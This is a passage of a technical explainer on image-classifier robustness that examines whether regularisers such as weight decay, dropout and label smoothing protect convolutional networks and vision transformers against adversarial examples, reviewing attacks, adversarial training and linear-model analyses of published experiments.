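# Weight decay, dropout and related penalties as defences against adversarial examples, and how network architecture changes their effect

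## Adversarial attacks, standard regularisers and the two kinds of network

An image classifier is a function that takes an array of pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the function's weights until the highest score usually lands on the right class for a set of labelled images. A large neural network has enough weights to memorise much of that set, including accidental details, and it then does worse on new images than on the ones it trained on. This problem is called overfitting, and engineers reduce it with techniques called regularisers, which add little computation. Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing are among the best known.

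Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported a second failing in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly, changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and got wrong answers. This worked for every network and every image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples, which is now the standard term. The best-established defence is to train on such images, which is slow. Regularisers add almost no computation and most training recipes already include them, so it would be convenient if they helped here too. The discussion below examines whether they do, and whether it matters if the network is a convolutional one or a transformer.

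### Attacks and robust accuracy

Any network will fail if an attacker may replace the picture altogether, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of which changes count. The usual form is a distance and a limit. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, the attacker may submit any valid image $x+\delta$ whose distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and wins if the network gives a class other than $y$. Two distances cover most of the literature:

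$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An L∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. An L2 limit restricts the total size of the change, which the attacker may spread over many pixels or concentrate in a few. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, the usual limits are 8/255 for L∞ (eight brightness levels out of 255) and 0.5 for L2. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well above the 0.5 limit, so scores under the two threat models are not directly comparable.

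To find a harmful $\delta$, Szegedy and colleagues ran a slow numerical optimisation for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training already computes how the loss $L$, the measure of error, changes with each weight. The same computation can show how the loss changes with each pixel, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises it:

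$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixels between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this made a maxout network (a type current at the time) misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

One long step can overshoot, because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps of size $a$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

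$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + a\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed set whenever a step moves it outside. For an L∞ limit, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. PGD often starts from a random point in the set, and an attacker can restart it several times and keep the best result.

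Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and threat model. It is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against all attacks in that threat model, since a better attack may succeed where the chosen one failed. For years, authors chose their own attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed test with nothing to tune. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and each maximises a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random changes and checks the network's output scores. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce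 and Hein ran the test on 49 published deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of them. For 13 models, the difference was more than ten percentage points.

The most common reason for such gaps is gradient masking. A network masks its gradients when it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples, a definition that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) takes from earlier work. The adversarial examples still exist, but PGD cannot find them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then breaks.

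One mechanism for masking bears directly on regularisers. A classifier turns its raw scores, the logits $z_k$, into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$, and the standard cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$. If the correct logit is far above the others, $p_y$ is so near 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network that came close to it by itself. It classified 81.30% of clean images correctly and kept 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of their improved PGD, which looks like near-immunity. The full AutoAttack brought it down to 40.22%. Weight decay and label smoothing both influence the size of the logits, so either could shift a measured robust accuracy by making the attack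 work better or worse, with the true robustness unchanged. (How to test for this comes up with the transformer claims below.)

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

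$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so each training step runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps, which adds seven gradient computations to every weight update.

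The defence partly works. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With perturbations limited to 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. AutoAttack later reduced a CIFAR-10 network from the same group to 44.04%. In these early results, accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger, but the later drops are smaller, which is roughly how a network without severe masking should behave. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

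### The regularisers

The oldest ones add a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. With $w_i$ for the individual weights, the L1 penalty, the L2 penalty and their sum, the elastic net, are

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2, \qquad \lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i| + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2.$$

The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties. The L1 penalty pushes every non-zero weight toward zero with the same force, regardless of its size, so it tends to drive many weights to zero. The L2 penalty pushes each weight in proportion to its size, so it shrinks large weights the most and leaves most of the small ones small but not zero.

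Weight decay skips the penalty and shrinks the weights directly. In the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take as the original, each step multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 and then takes the usual gradient step. People often use "weight decay" and "L2 penalty" as synonyms. For plain gradient descent that is harmless. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss without the penalty, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the L2 coefficient. Then

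$$\text{plain gradient descent:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_t + \lambda\theta_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

$$\text{Adam:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t + \lambda\theta_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c}.$$

The first line is weight decay with a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$. The second, which follows the simplified notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is for Adam, the optimiser behind most transformers. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, $\hat m_t$, and of its square, $\hat v_t$, and divides one by the root of the other ($c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The penalty sits inside the fraction, so Adam divides that too, and a weight with large recent gradients shrinks less than a weight with small ones. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of L2 coefficient makes the two procedures match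 under an optimiser of this type. Their fix, AdamW, takes the decay out of the fraction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c} - \eta\lambda\theta_t.$$

Decoupled weight decay cut Adam's test error on image classification by about 15% in relative terms. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the equivalence between an L2 penalty and weight decay fails even for gradient descent with momentum, the standard optimiser for convolutional networks, because the penalty enters the running average of gradients.

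Weight decay coefficients from different experiments may not be directly comparable. The last formula multiplies the decay by the learning rate, while Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm does not multiply it by the base learning rate. Even under the first convention, the learning rate changes the effect of a coefficient. A coefficient of 0.0001 at a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000 per step. A coefficient of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.001 is a thousand times larger but shrinks them only ten times as much, by one part in 10,000.

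Dropout leaves the weights alone and interferes with the signals passing through the network. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced it in a drastic form, with half the internal units switched off at random for each training image. If $h_i$ is the output of a unit and $q$ the probability of keeping it, then

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{r_i}{q}\, h_i, \qquad r_i = 1 \text{ with probability } q, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

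Dividing by $q$ keeps the average signal the same. Because other units are dropped at random, each unit has to learn a feature that is useful without depending on particular other units. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure as sampling from an exponential number of "thinned" networks. Dropout is normally off at test time, so the attacker faces one fixed network that uses every unit.

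Stochastic depth does the same to whole blocks of layers. It needs a residual network, one in which each block adds its output to its input, because such a block can vanish and still pass the signal on. For a block that computes $f_\ell$ on the incoming signal $H_{\ell-1}$, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, train with

$$H_\ell = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(b_\ell\, f_\ell(H_{\ell-1}) + H_{\ell-1}\big), \qquad b_\ell \in \{0,1\},$$

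where ReLU sets negative values to zero and $b_\ell$ is 1 with probability $p_\ell$. They let $p_\ell$ fall in a straight line from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, so a network of 54 blocks trains with about 40 of them on average. At test time all the blocks are present, and each $f_\ell$ is multiplied by its $p_\ell$. On CIFAR-10 this lowered test error from 6.41% to 5.25%.

Label smoothing changes the target. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 on the correct class, which no finite set of logits can deliver, so the correct logit keeps drifting away from the rest. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) proposed taking a small share $s$ of the probability and spreading it evenly over all $K$ classes:

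$$q_k = (1-s)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{s}{K},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With 1,000 classes and $s = 0.1$, the values in the original experiments, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The logits that match it exactly have a gap of $\ln 9001$, about 9.1. A wider gap now raises the loss. The gain in ordinary accuracy was modest, around 0.2 percentage points on ImageNet, the large photograph collection with those 1,000 classes.

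### The two kinds of network

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often three by three, across the image. Each output depends on a small neighbourhood, and the same weights apply everywhere. In the residual networks (ResNets) that most of the older robustness experiments use, a typical block runs convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, convolution, batch normalisation, and adds the result to the block's input. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015), rescales each output $u$ of the convolution using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that output over the current batch of images:

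$$\operatorname{BN}(u) = \gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learned. If all the weights in the convolution double, then $u$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ double too and the result stays the same, which complicates the idea that weight decay works by making a layer's output smaller.

The vision transformer (ViT) came from language processing. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and fed the sequence of vectors to a standard transformer. A 224-by-224 image in 16-by-16 patches gives 196 of them. With $z$ for the sequence, one block computes

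$$z' = z + \operatorname{Attention}(\operatorname{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \operatorname{MLP}(\operatorname{LN}(z')).$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each patch's vector by that vector's own mean and standard deviation and needs no batch. The MLP is a small two-layer network that treats every patch separately. All exchange between patches happens in self-attention:

$$\operatorname{Attention}(u) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V, \qquad Q = uW_Q,\; K = uW_K,\; V = uW_V.$$

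The product $QK^\top$ gives a score for every pair of patches, and the softmax turns these scores into proportions. Each patch then receives a mixture of the values $V$ in those proportions. Here $d$ is the length of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. Real models run several attentions in parallel and combine the results with one more weight matrix. Any patch can use information from any other from the first block onwards, whereas a convolutional network has to pass information from neighbour to neighbour.

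Engineers call this design pre-norm because the normalisation comes before the weight matrices. In the convolutional block, normalisation comes after them, and the effect of weight decay depends on that order.

Transformers also depend more on regularisers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their models, when trained on ImageNet "without strong regularization", were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. They attributed the gap to the models' lack of a built-in preference for local patterns. To improve performance on the smaller datasets, they tuned weight decay, dropout and label smoothing. By contrast, dropout had almost no benefit for Huang and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet with batch normalisation.

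### Average error and worst-case error

Test accuracy measures how often a network classifies unmodified images correctly, while robust accuracy measures how often it remains correct under the worst-case perturbation near each image. A regulariser that narrows the gap between training and test accuracy has improved test accuracy, but its definition does not involve robust accuracy. Even the gain in test accuracy is less dependable than the popularity of regularisers implies. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, compared the common techniques on ten datasets, using convolutional and plain fully connected networks. They found that the benefit varied with the dataset and the architecture, and that in many cases regularisation did harm.

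There is still a decent argument that weight penalties could help, based on the simplest classifier, which checks the sign of a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the sum by $w\cdot\delta$. An attacker can change it by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ under an L∞ limit of $\varepsilon$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ under an L2 limit. L1 and L2 penalties reduce these norms. But halving every weight also halves $w\cdot x$, so the same perturbation still flips the same images. A penalty helps only if it changes the weights relative to one another, away from directions that an attacker can exploit with small perturbations.

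The arithmetic above is exact for linear classifiers but only a rough guide for other networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks were vulnerable for much the same reason as this linear one: many tiny changes, all in the harmful direction, add up over thousands of pixels. This explanation has not held up well for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more bends in a network's behaviour along the line from an image to its FGSM version than in random directions, the reverse of what the linear explanation assumes.

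The first researchers on the subject were sceptical that regularisation would be enough. If adversarial examples came from overfitting, they should depend on the quirks of one network's training set and rarely fool a network trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST into two non-overlapping halves and trained networks on each. They took adversarial examples built against a network trained on one half and enlarged the distortion to a standard deviation of 0.1. A network of the same design trained on the other half misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. They concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting".

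Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that dropout, pretraining and model averaging do not significantly reduce vulnerability. Their maxout network with dropout had an error rate of only 0.94% on clean digits, but a network of this kind misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training on FGSM images lowered that figure to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size hardly changed it, giving 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. They pointed out that random noise has an expected effect of zero along any particular direction, so training rarely includes the combination of pixel changes an attacker would pick. The same concern applies to dropout, whose noise is also random, although it acts inside the network rather than on the pixels.

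Both papers predate batch normalisation, and the later one appeared nearly six years before the vision transformer. Szegedy and colleagues used no convolutional networks in their MNIST measurements.

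## Weight decay in a linear classifier and a small convolutional network

For a linear classifier, one line of algebra gives the exact worst perturbation, which would take far too much computation to find for a large deep network. The measured effect of a weight penalty on a linear classifier therefore doesn't depend on how good the attack was. The linear case also explains most of the results researchers got with heavy weight decay on a small convolutional network.

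### The attack as a penalty on the weights

Label the two classes $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let the classifier answer with the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. The margin $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the answer is right. An attacker with an L∞ limit of $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against its weight, $\delta=-\varepsilon y\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$, which leaves a margin of

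$$y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

This is FGSM, and a single step is exact here because the gradient has the same direction everywhere. The classifier stays correct while $m>\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The largest changes it tolerates on an image, under the two threat models, are therefore

$$r_\infty=\frac{m}{\|w\|_1},\qquad r_2=\frac{m}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Rescaling $w$ and $b$ together changes neither fraction, so a penalty on the length of the weights can help only by changing their direction.

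Adversarial training puts the attacked margin into the loss. For logistic regression, whose loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, it can stand next to an ordinary L1 penalty:

$$\text{adversarial training:}\quad \log\big(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

$$\text{L1 penalty:}\quad \log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The L1 norm of the weights appears inside the loss in the first line and outside it in the second. Differentiating the first line shows that the inside term pulls each non-zero weight toward zero with a force of $\varepsilon p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class after the attack. If an attacked image still has a margin of 5, $p$ is about 0.007 and the pull is almost gone. The outside term pulls with force $\lambda$ however well the classifier performs. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore concluded that L1 decay is more "worst case" than adversarial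 training. With many classes it overestimates the attack's effect even more, because it penalises every class's weights as if the attacker could perturb each output separately, when the same perturbation affects all of them. They expected hidden layers to increase the overestimate further.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a brief test of weight decay on a maxout network trained on MNIST. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.25$ worked well, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients let it train but "conferred no regularization benefit". The paper gives no FGSM error for any of the penalised networks, so the test is weak evidence about robustness.

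### A worked example

In a simple example, images have 101 pixels, and each pixel's value is its difference from mid-grey. In class $+1$, the first pixel is 0.5 and each of the other hundred is 0.05. In class $-1$, all the signs are reversed. One classifier uses only the first pixel, and another gives every pixel a weight proportional to its value in class $+1$.

| Weights | Margin | L1 norm | L2 norm | L∞ change tolerated | L2 change tolerated |
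|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pixel only: 1, then zeros | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportional: 0.5, then 0.05 a hundred times | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

The two classifiers agree on the score of every clean image, so no measurement on clean images could distinguish them. The first is more than five times as robust to L∞ attacks, but the second is more robust to L2 attacks. The first tolerates an L∞ change of 0.5 and the second an L2 change of 0.71, which are the largest changes any linear classifier can tolerate on these images.

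The penalty determines which pixels the classifier uses. With an L2 penalty, training stops when $\lambda_2 w=p\,s$, where $s$ is the vector of signals and $p$ is the probability of the wrong class on a clean image, so the weights are proportional to the signals. With an L1 penalty, a pixel can keep a non-zero weight only if $p\,s_i=\lambda_1$, and no pixel's $p\,s_i$ may exceed $\lambda_1$, so only the pixel with the strongest signal can keep one. The right penalty therefore depends on the threat model, and ordinary L2 weight decay is the wrong choice against an L∞ attack.

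Adversarial training against an L∞ attack favours the same kind of weights as an L1 penalty. If the weights have the same signs as the signals, the margin after the attack is $\sum_i |w_i|(s_i-\varepsilon)$, so a pixel helps only if its signal exceeds $\varepsilon$. The weak pixels still help at $\varepsilon=0.03$, but using any of them reduces the margin at $\varepsilon=0.1$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ or above, no pixel helps and the best weights are all zero.

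The example leaves out noise. If the strong pixel sometimes indicated the wrong class, a classifier that used only that pixel would be wrong just as often, and a hundred weak pixels would provide useful extra evidence. For this reason, giving up weak pixels for robustness usually lowers clean accuracy on real images. Noise also changes the L2 result. When the images in a class differ from one another, the weights end up proportional to the average signals only if the decay is heavy enough to keep $p$ near one half for every image.

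### When adversarial training and a penalty coincide

A lecture slide by Goodfellow (2016) describes adversarial training of linear models as "very similar to weight decay". *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) set the L∞ version next to the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, and pointed out how alike the two cost functions look. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, then proved when the solutions match. For squared error, they replace the attacker with a formula:

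$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-x_i\cdot w|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

Here $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm, which is L1 for an L∞ attack and L2 for an L2 attack. They also prove the classification version for any convex loss that decreases as the margin increases. This version has the same form as the logistic case above.

Expanding the square gives a cross term, $2\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ times the average absolute error, so the effective penalty is larger when the model fits worse. If the outputs are positive, the inputs average to zero and the weights are small enough, every error is positive and the average error equals the average output, which is constant. L∞ adversarial training then has the same solution as the lasso for some penalty strength $\lambda$, and similar reasoning links L2 adversarial training to ridge regression, which uses an L2 penalty. There is no formula for converting $\varepsilon$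 into $\lambda$. The match is approximate for inputs spread symmetrically around zero. When Ribeiro and colleagues varied the strength of the lasso and L∞ adversarial training on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable coefficients.

The resemblance fails for both large and small $\varepsilon$. A large enough $\varepsilon$ makes all the weights exactly zero, whereas ridge regression only shrinks them. When there are more weights than examples, as is usual for neural networks, adversarial training fits the training data perfectly at every $\varepsilon$ up to a threshold, and its solution is the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest dual norm. Ridge regression and the lasso converge to such a fit only as the penalty goes to zero.

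The norm used in the weight penalty also has to suit the norm that limits the attack. Ribeiro and colleagues derive a bound on the error that an L∞ attack adds to the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm, and this bound grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The L1 norm of $n$ weights can be up to $\sqrt n$ times their L2 norm. In the worked example, the ratio for the proportional weights is 7.8, close to the maximum of about 10. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images, the maximum would be 55.

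### Boundary tilting

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) attributed ordinary training's choice of a fragile direction to overfitting. They started from the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. Its weights are the difference between the two averages (the proportional weights in the worked example). They measured a trained classifier's vulnerability by the angle between its weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier.

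A boundary can tilt far from the nearest-centroid position with almost no loss of accuracy if it tilts in a direction in which the images hardly vary. In one calculation, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other direction. Increasing the tilt from 9 degrees to 81 degrees then changes the classification of only 0.2% of images. It also brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image, so an attacker can succeed with a perturbation about a sixth as large.

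Training uses this freedom to fit unusual images. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100-by-100 images, with noise on the left half and solid black or solid white on the right, and replaced 5% of them with pure noise. A regularised support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, misclassified about half of the pure-noise images, and its boundary tilted by 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the SVM classified every training image correctly, but its boundary tilted by 87 degrees and it had adversarial examples with barely visible perturbations. On the threes and sevens of MNIST, the tilt rose from 4 degrees under the strongest regularisation to 83 under the weakest. Test error was lowest in between, so some of the tilt improves accuracy and the rest is overfitting.

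Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explained how the penalty controls the tilt. Write $d$ for an image's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the image is on the wrong side, so that $m=\|w\|_2\,d$. When $\|w\|_2$ is large, only misclassified images have a noticeable loss, and training bends the boundary to suit them. When it is small, the logistic loss is close to $\log 2-\tfrac12\|w\|_2\,d$ for every image, and the way to reduce it is to increase the average distance. That average is

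$$\tfrac12\,\|c_+-c_-\|_2\cos\theta,$$

with $c_+$ and $c_-$ for the two class averages and $\theta$ for the tilt. Heavy L2 decay therefore drives the classifier toward the nearest-centroid one.

The argument is convincing, but it applies less widely than it seems to. It concerns average L2 distance, which is not robust accuracy and has little to do with L∞. It also requires the penalty to act on weights that multiply raw pixels. When Tanay and Griffin preprocessed the images by rescaling each pixel individually, a standard step, test error fell to 1.2%, but the lean was 86 degrees and an attacker could change the answer by altering pixels outside the digit. After the first layer, all of a deep network's weights multiply rescaled and recombined features rather than raw pixels.

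### Threes and sevens

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) made the fullest case for weight decay in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. They describe adversarial training as translating the data and weight decay as scaling the loss. Under an L2 attack, adversarial training replaces each distance $d$ with $d-\varepsilon$, as if every image had moved toward the wrong side of the decision boundary. Weight decay leaves the distances unchanged and reduces the factor $\|w\|_2$ that multiplies them, so correctly classified images continue to contribute to the loss. They argued that too much scaling can at worst cause underfitting, while too much translation pushes all the data onto the wrong side and makes training unstable. Their model failed to train at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

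That failure is weak evidence against adversarial training. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier could then tell the digits apart.

In their main experiment, Galloway and colleagues revisited Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression on threes and sevens, which misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of FGSM digits at $\varepsilon=0.25$. They set the initial weights to the average image of a three minus the average image of a seven, then trained for 10,000 steps with an L2 coefficient of 0.05. Error on FGSM digits fell to 59%, and error on clean digits rose to 4%. They also trained from random weights with much stronger penalties, and on FGSM images.

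| Training | Clean error | FGSM error, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' baseline | 1.6% | 99% |
| Centroid start, L2 coefficient 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 coefficient 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1 coefficient 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| L1 coefficient 32 | not given | 25% |
| Adversarial training on FGSM images | about 4% | about 29% |

Gaining 40 points of robustness for a loss of 2.4 points of accuracy is a good trade, as the paper says. However, the starting weights alone, before any training, accounted for 39 of those 40 points, with a clean error of about 5.2%. The run from random weights is better evidence for the penalty because it reached a similar result without those starting weights. The L1 penalty beat the L2 penalty by 21 points against this L∞ attack, as expected from the algebra.

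The last row is awkward for the paper's thesis that weight decay "appears superior". At about the same clean error, adversarial training had half the FGSM error of the L2 model. A companion paper, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, has figures for the same task at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The untrained centroid weights got 80.1% of FGSM digits right, and training with decay raised this to 81.1%. Training the same decayed model on adversarial examples gave 82.3%, and clean accuracy was also higher, at 96.7% against 95.0%. (It could backfire. With weights rounded to three bits, adversarial training cut FGSM accuracy from 73.8% to 18.8%.)

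Galloway and colleagues' evidence for weight decay came from a different threat model, an L0 limit, which restricts how many pixels change but not how far each one moves. They set the pixels with the most positive and most negative weights in the FGSM-trained model to full brightness. About 20 pixels were enough to reduce it to guessing, while the L2 model's accuracy declined slowly. This weakness is real, but adversarial training is not its cause, because the same attack worked on a model trained with a strong L1 penalty and no adversarial examples. Both methods penalise the L1 norm, which concentrates the weights on a few pixels. The strong-pixel classifier in the worked example would fail too if an attacker could change its one pixel freely. The undefended model also withstood the L0 attack, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that L2 decay was the one training method they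 tried that did reasonably well on both tests.

They also believed that adversarial training makes a network fit directions in which the data hardly vary, which is the tilting problem. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that it instead removes tilt along those directions. In a linear model, the answer may depend on the attack. L2 adversarial training penalises the same norm as weight decay and should move the boundary toward the nearest-centroid position, while L∞ training favours relying on a few pixels and can move the boundary away from it.

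### The small convolutional network

Scaling the weights changes the logits more in a network with several layers. Galloway and colleagues considered ReLU networks with no biases and no normalisation. Multiplying every weight in such a network by a positive constant $c$ multiplies the logits by $c$ to the power of the number of layers, so halving the weights of a four-layer network divides its logits by 16 without changing any prediction. As in the linear case, decay can affect robustness only by changing what the network goes on to learn.

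Tanay and Griffin found some evidence that weight decay helps LeNet, a small convolutional network, which they trained on all ten MNIST digits with decay coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.1. The network with heavier decay had a lower test error, 1.2% against 1.6%, and fooling it took perturbations with a larger L2 norm. Smaller logits do not explain the difference, because they adjusted both networks to the same median confidence before comparing them. But they compared the networks on only one example of each digit and did not report robust accuracy.

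Galloway and colleagues next trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs, with label smoothing and an L2 coefficient of 0.001. They compared it under several attacks with the wide residual network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. The smaller network had about 185,000 weights, 0.4% as many as the wide one. It also had no batch normalisation, which Galloway and others would blame in 2019 for some of the vulnerability of standard networks.

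Under L∞ PGD, the wide network was more accurate up to $\varepsilon=40/255$, five times the standard limit. The small network was more accurate beyond that, but its accuracy there was below about 15%, and guessing would score 10%. With 26% of pixel values swapped at random, the small network classified 63.1% of images correctly, against 31.7% for the wide network and 15.4% for an undefended wide network. Random swaps are a good test of resistance to corruption, but they are not an attack because nobody is searching for the worst swap.

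They also ran the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, a gradient-guided L0 attack that sets the most influential pixel values to their maximum. When it could change up to 1% of the values, it succeeded in 20% of attempts on the small network and 33% on the wide one, but this difference is unreliable because it comes from only ten source images. With a hundred images, the success rates were 26.9% and 28.4%. At a 5% limit, again with ten images, they were 88% and 89%.

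A bigger problem is that both networks had adversarial training. After the first 50 epochs, Galloway and colleagues trained the small network on seven-step PGD images at 8/255, the same recipe used for the wide one. The comparison therefore sets a small network with decay against a network more than 200 times its size, and it doesn't show whether decay is better than adversarial training. They also trained a control, the same small network with the same PGD training but no decay. Compared with this control, decay usually added between 3 and 6 percentage points of accuracy under L∞ PGD below 16/255, with a maximum of 6.8 at 5/255. Above 16/255, the network without decay was slightly better. Decay also helped against random swaps, most clearly when fewer than a fifth of the values had moved. These gains are useful for a method that takes little extra computation, but they fall far short of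 making decay a replacement for adversarial training.

Gradient masking probably did not inflate these gains. Weight decay shrinks the logits, which keeps the cross-entropy gradient from vanishing and makes PGD more effective. The control trained without decay was therefore more likely to look more robust than it was.

How good the small networks look also depends on the measure used. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa had combined PGD training and L2 decay in a similar three-layer network and stressed that it kept 72% of its clean accuracy under a 50-step attack at 8/255. The wide network kept only about 52% under its 20-step attack. But the small network's clean accuracy was just 56%, so it classified about 40% of attacked images correctly, against 45.8% for the wide one. The retained share is misleading on its own, because a classifier that gives every image the same label keeps all of its 10%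 accuracy. The small network did impressively well for its size, but its accuracy was still lower than the wide network's on attacked images and more than 30 percentage points lower on clean ones.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa then retrained the wide network with ten to a hundred times its usual L2 coefficient, which was still less than the small network's, and could not get it above 30% test accuracy. Tanay and Griffin had earlier written that weight decay seemed to help less "the more non-linear the model becomes". Depth may be part of the reason. The wide network also differs in having batch normalisation after its convolutions, which stops the length of a layer's weights from affecting its output.

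## How normalisation and attention change the effect of weight decay

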